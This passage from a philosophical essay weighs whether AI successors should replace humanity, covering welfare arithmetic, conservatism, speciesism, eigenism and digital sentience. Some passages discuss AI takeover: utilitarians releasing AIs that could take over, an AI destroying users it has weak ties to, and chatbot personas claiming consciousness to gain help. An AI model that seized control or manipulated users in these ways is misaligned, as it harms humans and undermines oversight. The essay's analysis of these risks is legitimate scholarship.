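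The 0.01 per cent is an illustration, and Bostrom and Shulman later considered other figures. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), they tentatively suggest three minimum levels, with a weaker case for each than for the one before. Everyone should have access to a fantastically good life, everyone should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, and existing humanity should control a significant fraction of all resources, such as 10 per cent. For eight billion people, the second minimum is only 0.0008 per cent in total. The third is a thousand times the share in policy C, which a total utilitarian could hardly consider a small loss.

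They also point out that, on total views, it doesn't matter where or when welfare occurs. A total utilitarian's share could therefore lie mostly in distant galaxies and in the distant future. Humans care a lot about keeping Earth, which is a negligible part of the universe's resources, so the two sides conflict less than one would expect from the percentages.

### Keeping the bargain

The harder task is to keep the bargain once the successors exist. Applying ordinary principles of equal treatment could undo it, even if nobody wished humans harm. Suppose a government pays eight billion people a basic income of $10,000 a year. If eight trillion digital minds then acquire an equal claim to the same fund, everyone gets about $10 a year, which might support a digital mind but not a human. With equal voting rights, the digital minds would also outnumber human voters by a thousand to one, so they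 could change the rules on property and taxes.

To protect the remaining humans, a society would have to treat them more favourably than digital minds, limit how fast digital minds could reproduce, or both. To assess limits on reproduction, Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. We would surely restrict the machine's use, so similar limits on digital minds need not be discriminatory. On favourable treatment, they note that many people accept the expense of protecting certain minorities; their examples are the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

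These comparisons make a protected share look reasonable, but someone would have to enforce it. One suggestion is to create a large majority of happy digital minds who want to uphold the arrangement and will design later generations to want the same. It is questionable whether engineering someone's consent to a rule that disadvantages them is fair. Parents and schools also try to shape children's values, but far less reliably, and children can grow up to reject what they were taught.

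### Token communities and diversity

Another possible reason to keep a small human population is that humans add to the variety of the world. Shiller considers this objection to replacement and compares humans with gorillas, giant pandas and blue whales. These animals' lives may be less valuable than ours, but we don't conclude that we should eradicate them and settle in their habitats.

Shiller agrees that something would be lost if identical artificial creatures used all of Earth's resources, however good their lives were. But he thinks we could produce more diversity by designing many kinds of creature than by sustaining a large number of humans, whose bodies and minds are much alike. Humans have also greatly reduced natural diversity, and an artificial population might need only part of the planet and leave the rest to nature.

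This reply is good against someone who values variety in general, but weaker against someone who values particular kinds, since a dozen new species of whale wouldn't make up for the loss of the blue whale. Shiller responds to this second group by allowing that we could keep a token number of humans in small communities. He doubts that the value of preserving a species gives us reason to keep more.

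For this he cites *Value and population size* (1983), where Hurka set out his variable-value view. Hong reports that Hurka also quoted Thomas Aquinas's remark that although an angel is better than a stone, it doesn't follow that two angels are better than an angel and a stone. The variable-value formula gives the first members of a kind far more value than later ones. If we apply it to humans alone and set *K* at ten million, a remaining population of ten million has half the upper limit of value for equally happy humans, and one of 100 million has 91 per cent of it.

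But this works only if we count humans and successors separately. If we treat them as a single population, a human is one more life among a trillion, and the same kind of formula counts against keeping the remnant, as above.

In *Multi-species population ethics with critical levels*, Cato and Ishida (2022) explore another way to separate kinds, by giving each species its own critical level. Suppose the level for humans is 5, and we must choose between one human with welfare of 100 and ten super-beneficiaries with welfare of 10,000 each. The human contributes 95 to the total, so the super-beneficiaries' critical level would have to be above 9,990.5 for the human to be the better choice. Even then, the view wouldn't favour keeping a *small* human population, because it is additive, so either each such replacement is an improvement or none is.

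Shiller also suggests that creating worse-off beings for the sake of diversity may be unfair. That objection would apply to his own token communities, because their members would live beside much happier neighbours. The arrangement does not clearly wrong anyone, since these members would have good lives and would not otherwise have existed. But someone who thinks it unfair can't consistently offer token communities as a concession.

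### Group prioritarianism

Hong wants a case for the remnant that relies on welfare alone, so that people who doubt that diversity has any value of its own can also accept it. His group prioritarianism gives priority to worse-off groups instead of worse-off individuals. It first adds up the welfare in each group and then applies a function *g* that rises more and more slowly. The value of an outcome is the sum of the results:

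*g*(total welfare of humans) + *g*(total welfare of successors)

One of his examples is a choice between a nature reserve and a shopping mall. The reserve would let the last 100 polar bears live, each with 5 units of welfare a year. The mall would destroy their habitat but give 1,000 people one extra unit each. The mall adds 1,000 units and the reserve preserves 500, yet many people would save the bears. Group prioritarianism can explain this because humans as a group already have so much welfare that another 1,000 units hardly matters, while the bears would lose all of theirs.

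To find the best division between humans and successors, let *x* be the percentage of resources that goes to humans and *y* the percentage that goes to successors. If *g* is the square root, the value to maximise is:

√(*ky*) + √*x*, where *x* + *y* = 100

At the best division, moving a little from one group to the other makes no difference to the total. A small extra amount adds value at a rate of √*k*/(2√*y*) if successors get it and 1/(2√*x*) if humans do. These rates are equal when *y* = *kx*, so *x* = 100/(1 + *k*). If *k* is 1,000, humans should get about 0.1 per cent.

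With *k* at 10,000 they should get 0.01 per cent, and Hong remarks on the match with Shulman and Bostrom's figure. The match means little, because the answer depends heavily on the choice of *g*. If *g* is the natural logarithm, *k* drops out altogether and each group gets half. More generally, if *g*(*w*) = *w*^*a*, with *a* between 0 and 1, the ratio of the human share to the successor share is:

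*x*/*y* = *k*^(−*a*/(1 − *a*))

The table shows the result when *k* is 1,000 and the resources could sustain eight billion humans.

| Function *g* | Human share of resources | Size of the remnant |
|---|---:|---:|
| Logarithm | 50% | 4 billion |
| *w*^0.1 | 32% | 2.5 billion |
| *w*^0.25 | 9.1% | 727 million |
| *w*^0.5 (square root) | 0.1% | 8 million |
| *w*^0.75 | 0.0000001% | 8 |
| *w* (the total view) | 0 | 0 |

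Hong's framework is therefore compatible with a human population of any size from half the world to a single household. He presents it as a family of views and doesn't claim to know which function is right. But without an independent reason to choose one, we can't use the framework to work out how many humans there should be.

The square root also doesn't stop the exchanges in Hong's own example, in which ten successors at 100 replace each of 100 humans at 1. The last exchange raises the value from 315.6 to 316.2, because the ideal number of humans to keep would be a tenth of a person. If successors already exist and there are at least 251 humans at the start, the last exchange makes things worse, and beneficent replacement is false. With billions of humans, the exchanges should stop while millions remain.

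Even so, giving successors everything would be only a small mistake. When *k* is 1,000, the best division has a value of 316.39, and giving successors everything has a value of 316.23, only 0.05 per cent less. Giving humans everything has a value of 10.

### Which groups count?

The results also depend on how we divide beings into groups. Hong's view becomes ordinary prioritarianism if every individual is a separate group, and it ranks outcomes as the total view does if humans and successors are one group. The best future contains no humans under either of these groupings.

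Hong suggests that the relevant groups are those that help explain large differences in welfare. Being a successor rather than a human would help explain such a difference, unlike having a surname that begins with K. But the successors might also differ greatly among themselves. Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from one another more than a human mind differs from a cat's. If there were 99 equally efficient kinds of successor, humans would get 1 per cent of resources under the logarithm, instead of the 50 per cent they would get if there were only one kind.

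A critic could invent a group for each level of welfare, such as everyone who is exactly as well off as Bob. Hong replies that we can't identify the relevant groups without asking which redistributions would make things better, and that nobody thinks Bob deserves priority because he is in a minority of one. He compares this with David Lewis's theory of counterfactuals, on which our judgments about what would have happened help determine which possible worlds count as similar to ours. This is a fair way to build a theory. But if we count humans as a group partly because we already think the world should keep some, the theory can organise that belief but gives a sceptic little reason to share it.

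### New groups and old welfare

Splitting a group creates a different problem. Suppose a society with 1,000 units of welfare starts to oppress bald people slightly. They become a separate group with 499 units, and everyone else has 500. On the square-root formula, the value rises from 31.6 to 44.7. Hong calls it ridiculous that oppression could improve the world, so he adopts the Strong Group-Affecting Principle, on which populations that contain different groups are incomparable.

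This implies that creating the successors would make the world neither better nor worse, so we have no reason to do it. It also implies that creating a new group by oppressing people wouldn't make the world worse. Hong accepts these consequences because a weaker principle might let the successors' enormous welfare outweigh the loss of humanity.

The principle also makes it harder to explain why losing humanity would be bad. If a world with only successors contains different groups from a world with a human remnant, the two are incomparable. Hong could answer that humanity belongs to both worlds because humans have already existed. It then seems that the human total should include the welfare of every human who has ever lived. Hong does want history to count, and one of his examples is a group that is now as well off as its former oppressors but still has a claim to reparations.

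If past welfare counts, the square-root formula can favour keeping no human population at all. Suppose 100 billion people have already lived, with the same average welfare as future humans, and *k* is 1,000. Humans as a group would already have so much welfare that, on the formula, no more should exist unless the future has resources for over 100 trillion human lives. At eight billion lives per generation, that would take 12,500 generations, or 375,000 years. Hong could avoid this result by treating humanity as an existing group but counting only its future welfare, but he would then lose his explanation of reparations.

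### Neglecting the masses

Hong raises a further problem for his own view in a case he calls Neglect the Masses. The Few are a handful of extremely well-off royals, and the Masses are an enormous population with lives barely worth living. A rare resource could either double the welfare of everyone in the Masses or create one more royal with an okay life. If the Masses already have more total welfare than the Few and *g* is concave enough, Hong's view favours creating the royal.

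Neither of the functions he uses is that concave. Doubling a group's welfare always multiplies its square root by 1.41 and adds 0.69 to its logarithm. Either increase is far more than one okay life would add to a group that is already rich. Hong's result needs a function that levels off, so that even doubling an enormous total adds almost nothing.

But the square root does give a milder version of it. Suppose the Few have 10,000 units in total and the Masses have a trillion. Giving 10 units to the Few then counts for about as much as giving 100,000 to the Masses. This is awkward for a view that Hong motivates partly by sympathy for disadvantaged groups.

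He suggests measuring each group's welfare with a variable-value formula instead of a simple sum, so that a vast number of poor lives doesn't make a group count as well off. Alternatively, he could accept the result, since humans are the Few compared with insects. He needs some response of this kind because of the small minds in the earlier example, which produce ten times as much welfare as humans from the same resources. The square-root formula would give them 91 per cent of the resources and humans 9 per cent. Any priority that protects humans from the small minds has to favour a few well-off beings over a multitude of badly off ones.

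### When there is no room for both

The remnant's survival matters little in most of these calculations, which becomes a serious problem if people can't have both a remnant and a vast successor population. AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an essay about utilitarians who work at AI companies, describes Shulman and Bostrom's compromise as one in which AIs get the cosmos and humans live in a terrarium. It objects that reserving a small share for humans doesn't protect them if utilitarians have to choose between humans and AIs, because they would almost certainly choose the AIs. In the essay's example, the public votes to keep humans in control of society. Utilitarians who think this will sacrifice too much future welfare might then release AIs that could take over, even at the risk of human extinction.

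On the total view, the arithmetic supports the objection. With 0.01 per cent of resources and *k* at 1,000, the remnant would provide about one ten-millionth of total welfare. A total utilitarian should therefore let it die out to avoid any risk above one in ten million of losing the entire future. If the successors could use the remnant's resources afterwards, its disappearance would increase total welfare even without that risk. Hong's square-root view protects the remnant more, but still implies sacrificing it to avoid a risk above one in 2,000.

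Defenders of the compromise can reply that, because it requires so few resources, everyone has a reason to prevent the choice from arising. If 0.01 per cent of resources is enough to win the cooperation of people who would otherwise resist, a total utilitarian should commit to the compromise early and help build institutions that can enforce it. Breaking the commitment later would also make such bargains harder to reach, because people who expected to be betrayed would have no reason to share power.

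The reply is persuasive while the two sides still need each other. It gives less assurance once one side no longer needs the other, or when a disaster leaves time to save only one of them. Humans would then have to rely on people keeping a promise even when those people rank the outcome of breaking it higher. Shulman and Bostrom's appeal to moral error may help more here, since someone who seriously doubts the total view has a reason to keep the small human population even when the bargain no longer benefits them.

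The claim about what utilitarians would do is also a prediction about people, and the essay accepts that perhaps none of the people it discusses would endorse extinction. In *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA’s*, an online discussion that attributes the essay to Dan Hendrycks, one participant argues that a utilitarian can favour human survival and control because AIs might have no welfare, or might suffer. Another points out that a powerful AI with the wrong goals wouldn't maximise anyone's welfare. These are good reasons for utilitarians to be careful now, but they would no longer apply if people became confident that the successors would flourish.

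A theory that protects humans in a forced choice has to give their survival a weight that stays large however efficient the successors become. Hong's logarithm does this if we count only future welfare. The logarithm of a group's welfare falls without limit as that welfare approaches zero, so no gain to the successors could make up for losing the last humans. But the same would be true of the last polar bears, and if people could save only one of the two groups, the formula would give no basis for choosing between them.

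## Reasons that a welfare sum leaves out: existing value, attachment and partiality

People who want humanity to continue mostly do so because it already exists, because they belong to it, or because they think it has a value of its own, rather than because of a welfare calculation. Handfield argues that the most important reasons for prolonging the species are partial and come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He expects impartial reasons to favour ending the species eventually, so our descendants may well face a conflict between the two. If the partial reasons are only prejudice, the conflict is easily resolved in favour of the impartial ones.

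### Keeping what already exists

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could replace them. Suppose a sculptor can make a slightly better statue only by destroying a fine one. Cohen thinks that anyone who happily makes this trade mistreats the first statue, because they care about its beauty and not about the statue itself. He adds that a thing can matter to someone because of their special relation to it, and that we should accept some things as given instead of shaping everything to suit ourselves.

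The bias isn't absolute. Bader (2013), in *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a review of Cohen's book of that name, expresses it as an inequality. Let *x* be the value of the existing thing, *y* the value of its replacement, and Δ(*x*) the extra weight that the existing thing has because it exists. We should make the exchange only if:

*y* − *x* > Δ(*x*)

If a human future is worth 100 and the extra weight is 50, a successor future must be worth more than 150 to justify replacing us. In Hong's example, total welfare rises from 100 to 100,000. If we measure value by that total, the extra weight would have to be 999 times humanity's value to prevent the change. Cohen's bias is therefore a reason not to replace humanity for a modest gain, but would have to be enormous to prevent replacement by super-beneficiaries.

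Bader doubds that extra value can explain the bias at all, because the successors would have it too once they existed. Suppose the successors are worth 140, and existing would add 70. Judged beforehand, replacing us would lose 150 and gain 140. Judged afterwards, it lost 150 and gained 210. We should therefore dread the replacement and then be glad it happened. Bader thinks it more promising to say that existing things have a status we must respect. Such a status could rule out an exchange, whereas extra value only raises how much the replacement must be worth.

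In gradual replacement, though, every existing person lives out their life, so the thing lost must be humanity itself. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen cites Cohen and Frick for the view that we should want to conserve humanity.

Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, points out that we don't always have a reason to conserve valuable things. We have no reason to make a chalk drawing on a pavement last forever, or to prolong a pleasant sensation when we could have a better one. Cohen's principle also favours whatever exists now. If All Souls, the Oxford college that is one of his favourite examples, turned into a Christian rock label, his principle would give us a reason to preserve the label and none to restore the college. By the same reasoning, it would favour keeping humanity's successors even if people regretted the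 replacement and could still bring humanity back.

Scheffler bases conservatism on attachment instead. In his view, we have reason to preserve the valuable things we value, and we can't be attached to things that don't exist yet. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, similarly argues that breaking an attachment is painful, which gives us a reason to favour things that somebody is attached to. These accounts explain why present people may prefer humanity to its possible successors. But if each generation grew up with fewer humans and more successors, its attachments would change, and the last humans might have little reason to object. Attachment is therefore more a reason to slow replacement than to prevent its completion.

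Nebel proposes a third kind of conservatism, on which we should preserve something worth caring about for its own sake when its continued existence is good for it. A possible replacement has no similar claim, because never existing isn't bad for it. This view protects living people, but it protects humanity only if things can go well or badly for humanity itself, as well as for its members. Nebel is inclined to think that ecosystems, friendships and works of art have a good of their own. He also thinks a conversation can reach its proper end, after which continuing isn't good for it. Lenman's point that a species has no natural life story suggests that humanity has no proper end, but it could equally suggest that humanity has no good of its own.

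A consequentialist can accept some of this and still add up value. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) explains many of Cohen's cases by treating historical significance as a source of value. Humanity has a long history that new successors would lack, so replacing us would lose something that welfare doesn't measure. But once historical significance is part of the sum, a large enough gain in welfare could outweigh it.

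The number of humans a conservative would want to keep depends on what they want to conserve. The remnant of 800,000 people described earlier would preserve the species, but probably not its great cities or most of its roughly 7,000 languages. Conservatism about ways of life therefore requires a far larger population than conservatism about the species. It may also permit people to change. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (2013) develops Cohen's remarks into an argument against enhancing human beings and concludes that the argument does not succeed.

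### Humanity as valuable for its own sake

In *On the survival of humanity* (2017), Johann Frick contrasts two reasons for ensuring that humanity survives. One is that we should maximise the number of happy lives ever lived. The other is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that sustaining it is the appropriate response.

The second reason gives us grounds to prefer future humans to successors, which person-affecting views did not. Someone who accepts it can stay neutral about creating happy people and still say that people have a reason to have some children, because humanity would otherwise end. Creating happy successors would not satisfy this reason, however many there were.

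Frick's argument counts against complete replacement, but it seems to require only that some humans remain, since humanity survives with 800,000 members just as it does with eight billion. It is therefore not a reason to have many children. A defender could add that humanity must flourish as well as survive, and that a small protected group couldn't support much science or art.

*Human extinction and conditional value* distinguishes "outright" from "conditional" views of humanity's value. If humans could survive only in permanent agony, their survival might still add something good on an outright view, but it might not on a conditional one. Conditional views seem more plausible, but the case against replacement then depends on the condition. If the condition is that human lives are worth living, they could easily meet it. If it is that no one else can do what humans do, the existence of capable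 successors would remove humanity's special value.

Frick's argument also depends on what humanity's survival consists in, a question Frick leaves open. According to *‘Humanity’*, most people treat humanity more like a corporate body that is independent of its members than like the set of humans alive at a given time. If humanity is mainly a culture, it might survive through successors who carried on its languages, art and science, and its final value would be no objection to them. If it is a biological line, it would survive even in Frick's generations with no inherited culture. Requiring both biology and culture avoids these results, but then one has to explain why so much value would disappear if the art, science and friendship continued in different bodies.

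### Whose side are you on?

Bernard Williams's essay *The Human Prejudice* rejects the idea that humanity must justify its importance to the universe. Williams argues that human beings matter to one another, and that there is no cosmic point of view from which they either matter or fail to matter. A teaching outline of the essay, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, includes his example of a human being trapped in a burning building. People will try to help because a human being is trapped, without first asking how intelligent the person is or how much welfare they can have.

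Williams then imagines benevolent, fair-minded aliens who are wiser than we are and offer to manage our affairs. They might conclude that things would go better if they removed us. Someone who thinks morality is completely impartial should apparently help them. Williams thinks the only question left to ask such a person is which side they are on.

The case is difficult because the aliens are benevolent. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) quotes the same question about an attack by malevolent aliens, where hardly anyone would hesitate. It predicts that moral visitors would leave us alone, following something like the "prime directive" of science fiction, which forbids interference with less developed civilisations. That may be true of some moral visitors, but total utilitarians who could make better use of Earth's resources would have a reason to interfere.

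Singer objects that such loyalty is speciesism, a bias towards one's own species that he compares to racism and sexism. If a human and another animal suffer equally, he thinks their suffering matters equally, and that species alone is no better a reason for preference than race. Shiller extends the comparison to replacement. He understands why creatures attached to their own existence would hesitate to accept his conclusion, but says that such attachments also produce biases in favour of our own sex, subculture and race, and that we must try to set them aside to judge his argument fairly. Singer also objects to Williams's question, because people ask it in wars and ethnic conflicts to silence anyone who doubts the cause.

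Williams responds to the comparison with racism by arguing that racists rarely offer race alone as a reason. They usually claim that the people they despise are stupid or dangerous, and these claims are false. But people openly give "she's a human being" as a reason to help someone, and mean it. This difference is real, but it doesn't answer the objection, because someone who made no false claims about other races and cared less about their suffering would still be a racist.

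*A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) defends Williams against Singer and Savulescu. Savulescu objects that Williams underestimates how similar speciesism is to racism and sexism, and that species membership is arbitrary. He also objects that Williams relies on internalism about reasons, the disputed view that we have a reason to do something only if it connects with what we already care about. If internalism is true, the aliens may be unable to give an ordinary person a reason to accept removal, but a human who cares only about total welfare would have no reason to resist it.

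The question of sides has the most force when somebody else imposes the replacement. If humans chose to have fewer children and let successors take over, there would be no opposing side. Williams's argument therefore supports refusing to be removed, but it doesn't rule out a replacement that humanity freely chooses.

### Loyalty and prejudice

Most people who reject racism still think it is fine to care more about their own children than about other people's, so favouring one's own isn't always prejudice. One difference between acceptable favouritism and prejudice is how they affect outsiders. A father may spend his savings on his daughter's education instead of a stranger's, but he may not steal the stranger's savings to pay for it.

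By this standard, declining to create successors looks more like loyalty than like racism or sexism, which harm people who already exist. A successor that nobody creates loses nothing, so Shiller's comparison is weaker than it first appears. The comparison becomes much stronger once successors exist. Enslaving them, or ignoring their pain because they aren't human, would be as hard to defend as treating people that way because of their race.

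Shiller could answer with the example of a government that arranges for only children of the majority race to be born. The policy is plainly racist, even though no unborn person loses anything. But it also insults and threatens living members of the minority, whereas there are no successors to insult or threaten until someone creates one.

Loyalty to humanity is also more like patriotism than like loyalty to a child, because it doesn't rest on a shared life. Nearly all humans are strangers to one another, and those who will live in a thousand years have no relationship with anyone alive today. People disagree about whether patriotism is a virtue. Someone who thinks it is will find it easier to accept a preference for human descendants over equally happy successors.

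Panickssery says she opposes artificial successors because of a biological preference for her own kind, much as she prefers her relatives to random people with similar traits. She admits that this preference would be hard to justify as a claim about objective value, and she doesn't expect anyone else to prefer her family to their own. But she thinks people can agree to defend everyone's right to favour their own families, and that most people would also prefer humanity to continue.

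But biology has also given us preferences that we try to suppress, such as a desire to hurt people who oppose us. A preference's origin therefore neither justifies nor discredits it. We can better judge a preference by asking whether we still endorse it on reflection, and whether acting on it would damage other things we care about. For many people, wanting human descendants would pass both tests, at least if they could have them without mistreating anyone.

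A preference of this kind gives a reason to oppose replacement only to people who have it. It could fade if people came to love artificial beings as they love their grandchildren. A small remaining human population might not satisfy it, because people who want descendants of their own would get little comfort from the survival of a few other families.

### Eigenism: welfare weighted by connection

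Hendrycks's 2026 preprint *Eigenism* tries to express partiality as a formula. It holds that agents should care about a being's welfare in proportion to how much of the agent's own pattern that being carries. An agent's pattern includes its memories, relationships, values and history. For an agent with pattern *u*, the value of an outcome is:

*S*ᵤ = Σ *c*ᵤ(*i*) × *w*(*i*)

Here *w*(*i*) is the welfare of being *i*, and *c*ᵤ(*i*) is its connectedness to the pattern, from 0 to 1. Someone who assigns a connectedness of 1 to herself and 0 to everyone else is an egoist, and someone who gives every being equal weight is a utilitarian. Communities have patterns too, and Hendrycks thinks public officials should protect their own community's pattern instead of trying to maximise everyone's welfare.

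The formula doesn't determine which outcome is better for the world, because each agent has its own pattern. It can imply both that a human community should resist replacement and that the successors should go ahead with it.

Hendrycks measures connectedness by treating a pattern as a collection of separate pieces of information and dividing the credit for each piece equally among everyone who carries it. If only two people remember a conversation, each gets half the credit, while each speaker of a language with a billion speakers gets a billionth of the credit for it. This method is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among people who contribute to a shared result.

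Hendrycks's appendix uses this rule to answer the repugnant conclusion. Suppose everyone in a community has a welfare of 100, and generic pieces such as language and common knowledge make up 20 per cent of its pattern. The community's value by its own standard is 100. Now 99 strangers at welfare 1 join for every existing member. They carry only the generic pieces, but they are so numerous that they take 99 per cent of the credit for them:

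0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 80.4

The newcomers nearly double total welfare but lower the community's value by about 20 per cent. Even infinitely many newcomers couldn't reduce that value below 80.2.

The appendix covers only adding people. To represent replacement, we also have to remove the humans, and then nobody carries the other 80 per cent of the pattern. The value is then 0.2 times the successors' welfare, however many successors there are.

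| Who lives | Value by the human community's standard |
|---|---:|
| Humans at 100 | 100 |
| Small minds at 0.01 | 0.002 |
| Super-beneficiaries at 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Humans at 100, with 99 super-beneficiaries for each | 2,060 |

Under the formula, replacing humanity with the small minds is a clear loss, but replacing it with the super-beneficiaries is a large gain, even though they are strangers who share only generic traits with us. In the appendix, adding strangers made things worse because they were less happy than the people already there. The same calculation counts adding happier strangers as a gain. If successors carry 20 per cent of our pattern, replacement is an improvement once they are more than five times as well off as humans. If they are a hundred times as well off, the formula rules out replacement only if they carry less than 1 per cent of our pattern.

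Hendrycks's proposal to divide credit for shared traits prevents replacement by sheer numbers, but he claims that it prevents replacement in general. Whether it prevents replacement by much happier successors depends on how alien they are. Keeping humans alongside them still adds value, but only about 3 per cent in this example. The community would therefore give up its human members if the humans' resources could make the successors slightly happier.

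### Successors who inherit our culture

Successors brought up on human languages, stories and memories would be less alien. Hendrycks estimates a typical person's connectedness at 0.085 to an only child, 0.070 to a close AI companion (assuming the AI is sentient) and 0.020 to a best friend. Elsewhere he describes AIs that share a community's life as carriers of its pattern alongside humans. So successors raised in human culture would probably count as connected, especially if they had lived and worked with us.

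This makes replacement easier to justify. If the successors carried 60 per cent of the community's pattern, they would need to be only two-thirds better off than humans for replacement to be an improvement. That may satisfy someone who cares mainly about human culture, but it won't reassure anyone who wants human beings to continue.

Hendrycks would not welcome a rapid takeover. He wants AIs to join society through particular roles and relationships, and thinks they shouldn't have much autonomy until they have done so. On his theory, replacement should therefore be slow, and it is impermissible while successors are still too alien. But the theory gives little reason to keep the distant future human, since connectedness also fades between human generations. If each generation passed on 90 per cent of our pattern, only about 0.5 per cent would remain after 50 generations. Hendrycks says that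 beings a million years from now would be alien to us.

### What eigenism permits towards strangers

The same estimates permit extreme neglect of people alive today. A typical person carries 0.577 of their own pattern, while all 7.8 billion strangers from other cultures together carry 0.0049 of it. One unit of welfare for you therefore counts for more than giving 100 units to each of those strangers. People from your own culture count for only slightly more. If your life contains 100 units over 80 years, saving a million people from your culture who each have 100 units still to come counts for about as much as nine hours of your own life.

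Hendrycks thinks it can be rational to support a policy that inconveniences you but greatly improves millions of lives, because strangers matter enough when taken together. By his figures, which he calls illustrative, the inconvenience would have to be tiny. He also argues that cruelty to strangers attracts blame and damages the cooperation everyone relies on. This is a good reason for most people to behave decently, but a weak one for anyone powerful enough to ignore blame.

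That could include the successors. A powerful AI that followed eigenism would have almost no direct concern for humans it had never known. Hendrycks warns that an AI with only shallow ties to its users would lose nothing of itself by destroying them. He proposes that AIs build close relationships with particular people, whom they would then want to protect. He also hopes that AIs that discarded weaker partners would lose the trust of other AIs. Humans without an AI companion would have to depend on this second, less direct protection.

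## From a ranking to a decision: measurement, uncertainty and who decides

The calculations so far have used invented figures for successors' welfare. Anyone who wanted to act on the results would need real figures, which means knowing whether the successors could feel anything, which of their lives were worth living, how their welfare compared with ours and how many of them there were, though even counting is hard with digital minds.

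### Measuring a digital mind

Bostrom and Shulman think that the right kind of computation can produce consciousness whatever the hardware is made of, so a sufficiently detailed simulation of a human brain would be conscious. They find it unclear whether present AI systems are conscious to any degree. They note that many theories of consciousness, taken literally, imply that extremely simple programs are slightly conscious, though those theories may be wrong. The small minds in the earlier examples could therefore be very good at producing welfare or have none at all.

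In September 2026, AI Frontiers reported emerging evidence that AI models behave as if they experience pain and pleasure, but no conclusive proof that they do. Such behaviour is weaker evidence in a language model than in an animal, because the model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing about pain and pleasure and could reproduce the behaviour without the feelings. If a model consistently gave something up to avoid a certain task, that would be better evidence of a preference, but it wouldn't prove that the model feels anything, since a chess program also avoids losing its queen.

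Models' reports about themselves are no more reliable. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an online essay about how belief in replacement spreads, describes opposing pressures on these reports. Chatbot personas that claim to be conscious may get more help from users and so become more common, while companies often instruct their systems to deny being conscious.

Even if we knew that the successors were sentient, we would still have to find their neutral level. We can ask people whether they are glad to be alive, but asking an AI is less useful when its designer has chosen the answer. Bostrom and Shulman recommend designing AIs that are likely to approve of having been created, but also trying not to create a miserable mind even if it would approve. To follow both recommendations, we need a test of an AI's welfare other than asking it. For the small minds, the test would also have to be extremely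 precise, because a tiny error about their neutral level could turn a positive total into a negative one.

The next task is to put different kinds of being on one scale. Rethink Priorities, whose estimates for pigs and chickens O'Brien uses, has developed a method for animals. The method assumes that welfare consists of pleasure and pain. Its researchers list traits that may indicate how intense a species' feelings can be, such as play and anxiety-like behaviour, and check the evidence for each. They combine the results under several models and multiply by the probability that the species is sentient. In a very simple version, an animal with 40 of the 80 traits found in humans would score 0.5, and an 80 per cent chance of sentience would reduce this to 0.4.

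On a scale where humans are 1, the central estimate for honeybees is about 0.07. All the estimates are very uncertain, and those for pigs range from about 0.005 to slightly above 1. A critic can object that the number of traits is a poor guide to how intensely a creature feels, since one with few kinds of feeling might feel them very strongly. O'Brien himself calls it a big assumption that welfare can be compared between species.

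The method would be even less reliable for AI systems. Pigs and humans inherited similar nervous systems from common ancestors, which gives us some reason to think similar behaviour has similar causes. A language model has no such ancestry and might score well by imitation. It might also have kinds of welfare that aren't on a list compiled for animals.

Welfare may not be all that matters. In their summary of a podcast interview with Andreas Mogensen, Qureshi and Wiblin include the possibility that beings without welfare matter morally because they are autonomous. A world containing only such beings would have a welfare total of zero, so their lives would have no value on the total view.

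### Copies and fast minds

Suppose a data centre runs a million identical copies of a contented program for one calendar year, at a thousand times the speed of human thought. The amount of contented life it produces depends on how we count:

| | Counting subjective time | Counting calendar time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Every copy counts | 1 billion years | 1 million years |
| Identical copies count once | 1,000 years | 1 year |

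Bostrom and Shulman favour the largest figure. They hold that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one, and that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation.

It is hard to believe that torturing a second copy of a mind does no further harm, though one might doubt that the millionth copy adds anything, just as another copy of a novel adds nothing to the story. Counting identical copies once also makes the total jump suddenly. A million identical copies that each lived 1,000 years would count as 1,000 years of life, but if each received a slightly different input and so had a slightly different experience, they would count as a billion.

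Counting every copy also raises problems. Some computers perform each step on two processors to catch errors. If a digital mind running on such a computer has two sets of experiences, an engineer could double the happiness of digital minds by adding backup hardware. If it has only one set, we need to know how separate two runs must be to count as two. Bostrom and Shulman also mention the possibility that a more robust implementation contains a greater quantity of experience.

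### A one per cent chance

On the total view, replacement can have the higher expected value even if the successors are probably not sentient. Suppose a human future is worth 1 unit of welfare, and successors would produce 1,000 units if they are sentient and none if they aren't. If the chance that they are sentient is 1 per cent, the expected value of replacement is 10 units, ten times the value of keeping humanity, although there is a 99 per cent chance that it leaves a world with no welfare.

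Expected value would favour humanity only if the successors were less than 0.1 per cent likely to be sentient. Nobody has a tested way to tell a probability of 1 per cent from one of 0.01 per cent here, so the decision could depend on a guess. The result also depends on ignoring the possibility that the successors might be miserable. A further 0.9 per cent chance that they were sentient and had welfare of minus 1,000 would make the two options equally good.

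The same arithmetic applies to far smaller probabilities. Suppose a stranger promises to create 10^52 happy digital lives if you hand over your wallet. Even if the chance that he can do it is one in 10^40, the expected gain is a trillion lives. If you think the chance is smaller, he can promise more lives. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, named this problem Pascal's mugging. Most people think there is something wrong with reasoning that leads you to hand over the wallet.

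One response is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a million. But a 1 per cent chance that machines are sentient is well above any sensible threshold, so this would block the mugger's argument but not the argument for replacement. The rule also depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. The 1 per cent might consist of 100,000 different ways for a machine to be sentient, each with a probability of one in ten million. If we ignored each of them, we would ignore the whole 1 per cent.

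Another response is to be cautious about risk, so that a gain of 1,000 units counts for less than a thousand times as much as a gain of one. If we take the square root of the total in each outcome, the human future scores 1 and a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 units scores about 0.32. Humanity is then the better choice unless the chance of sentience is above 3.2 per cent.

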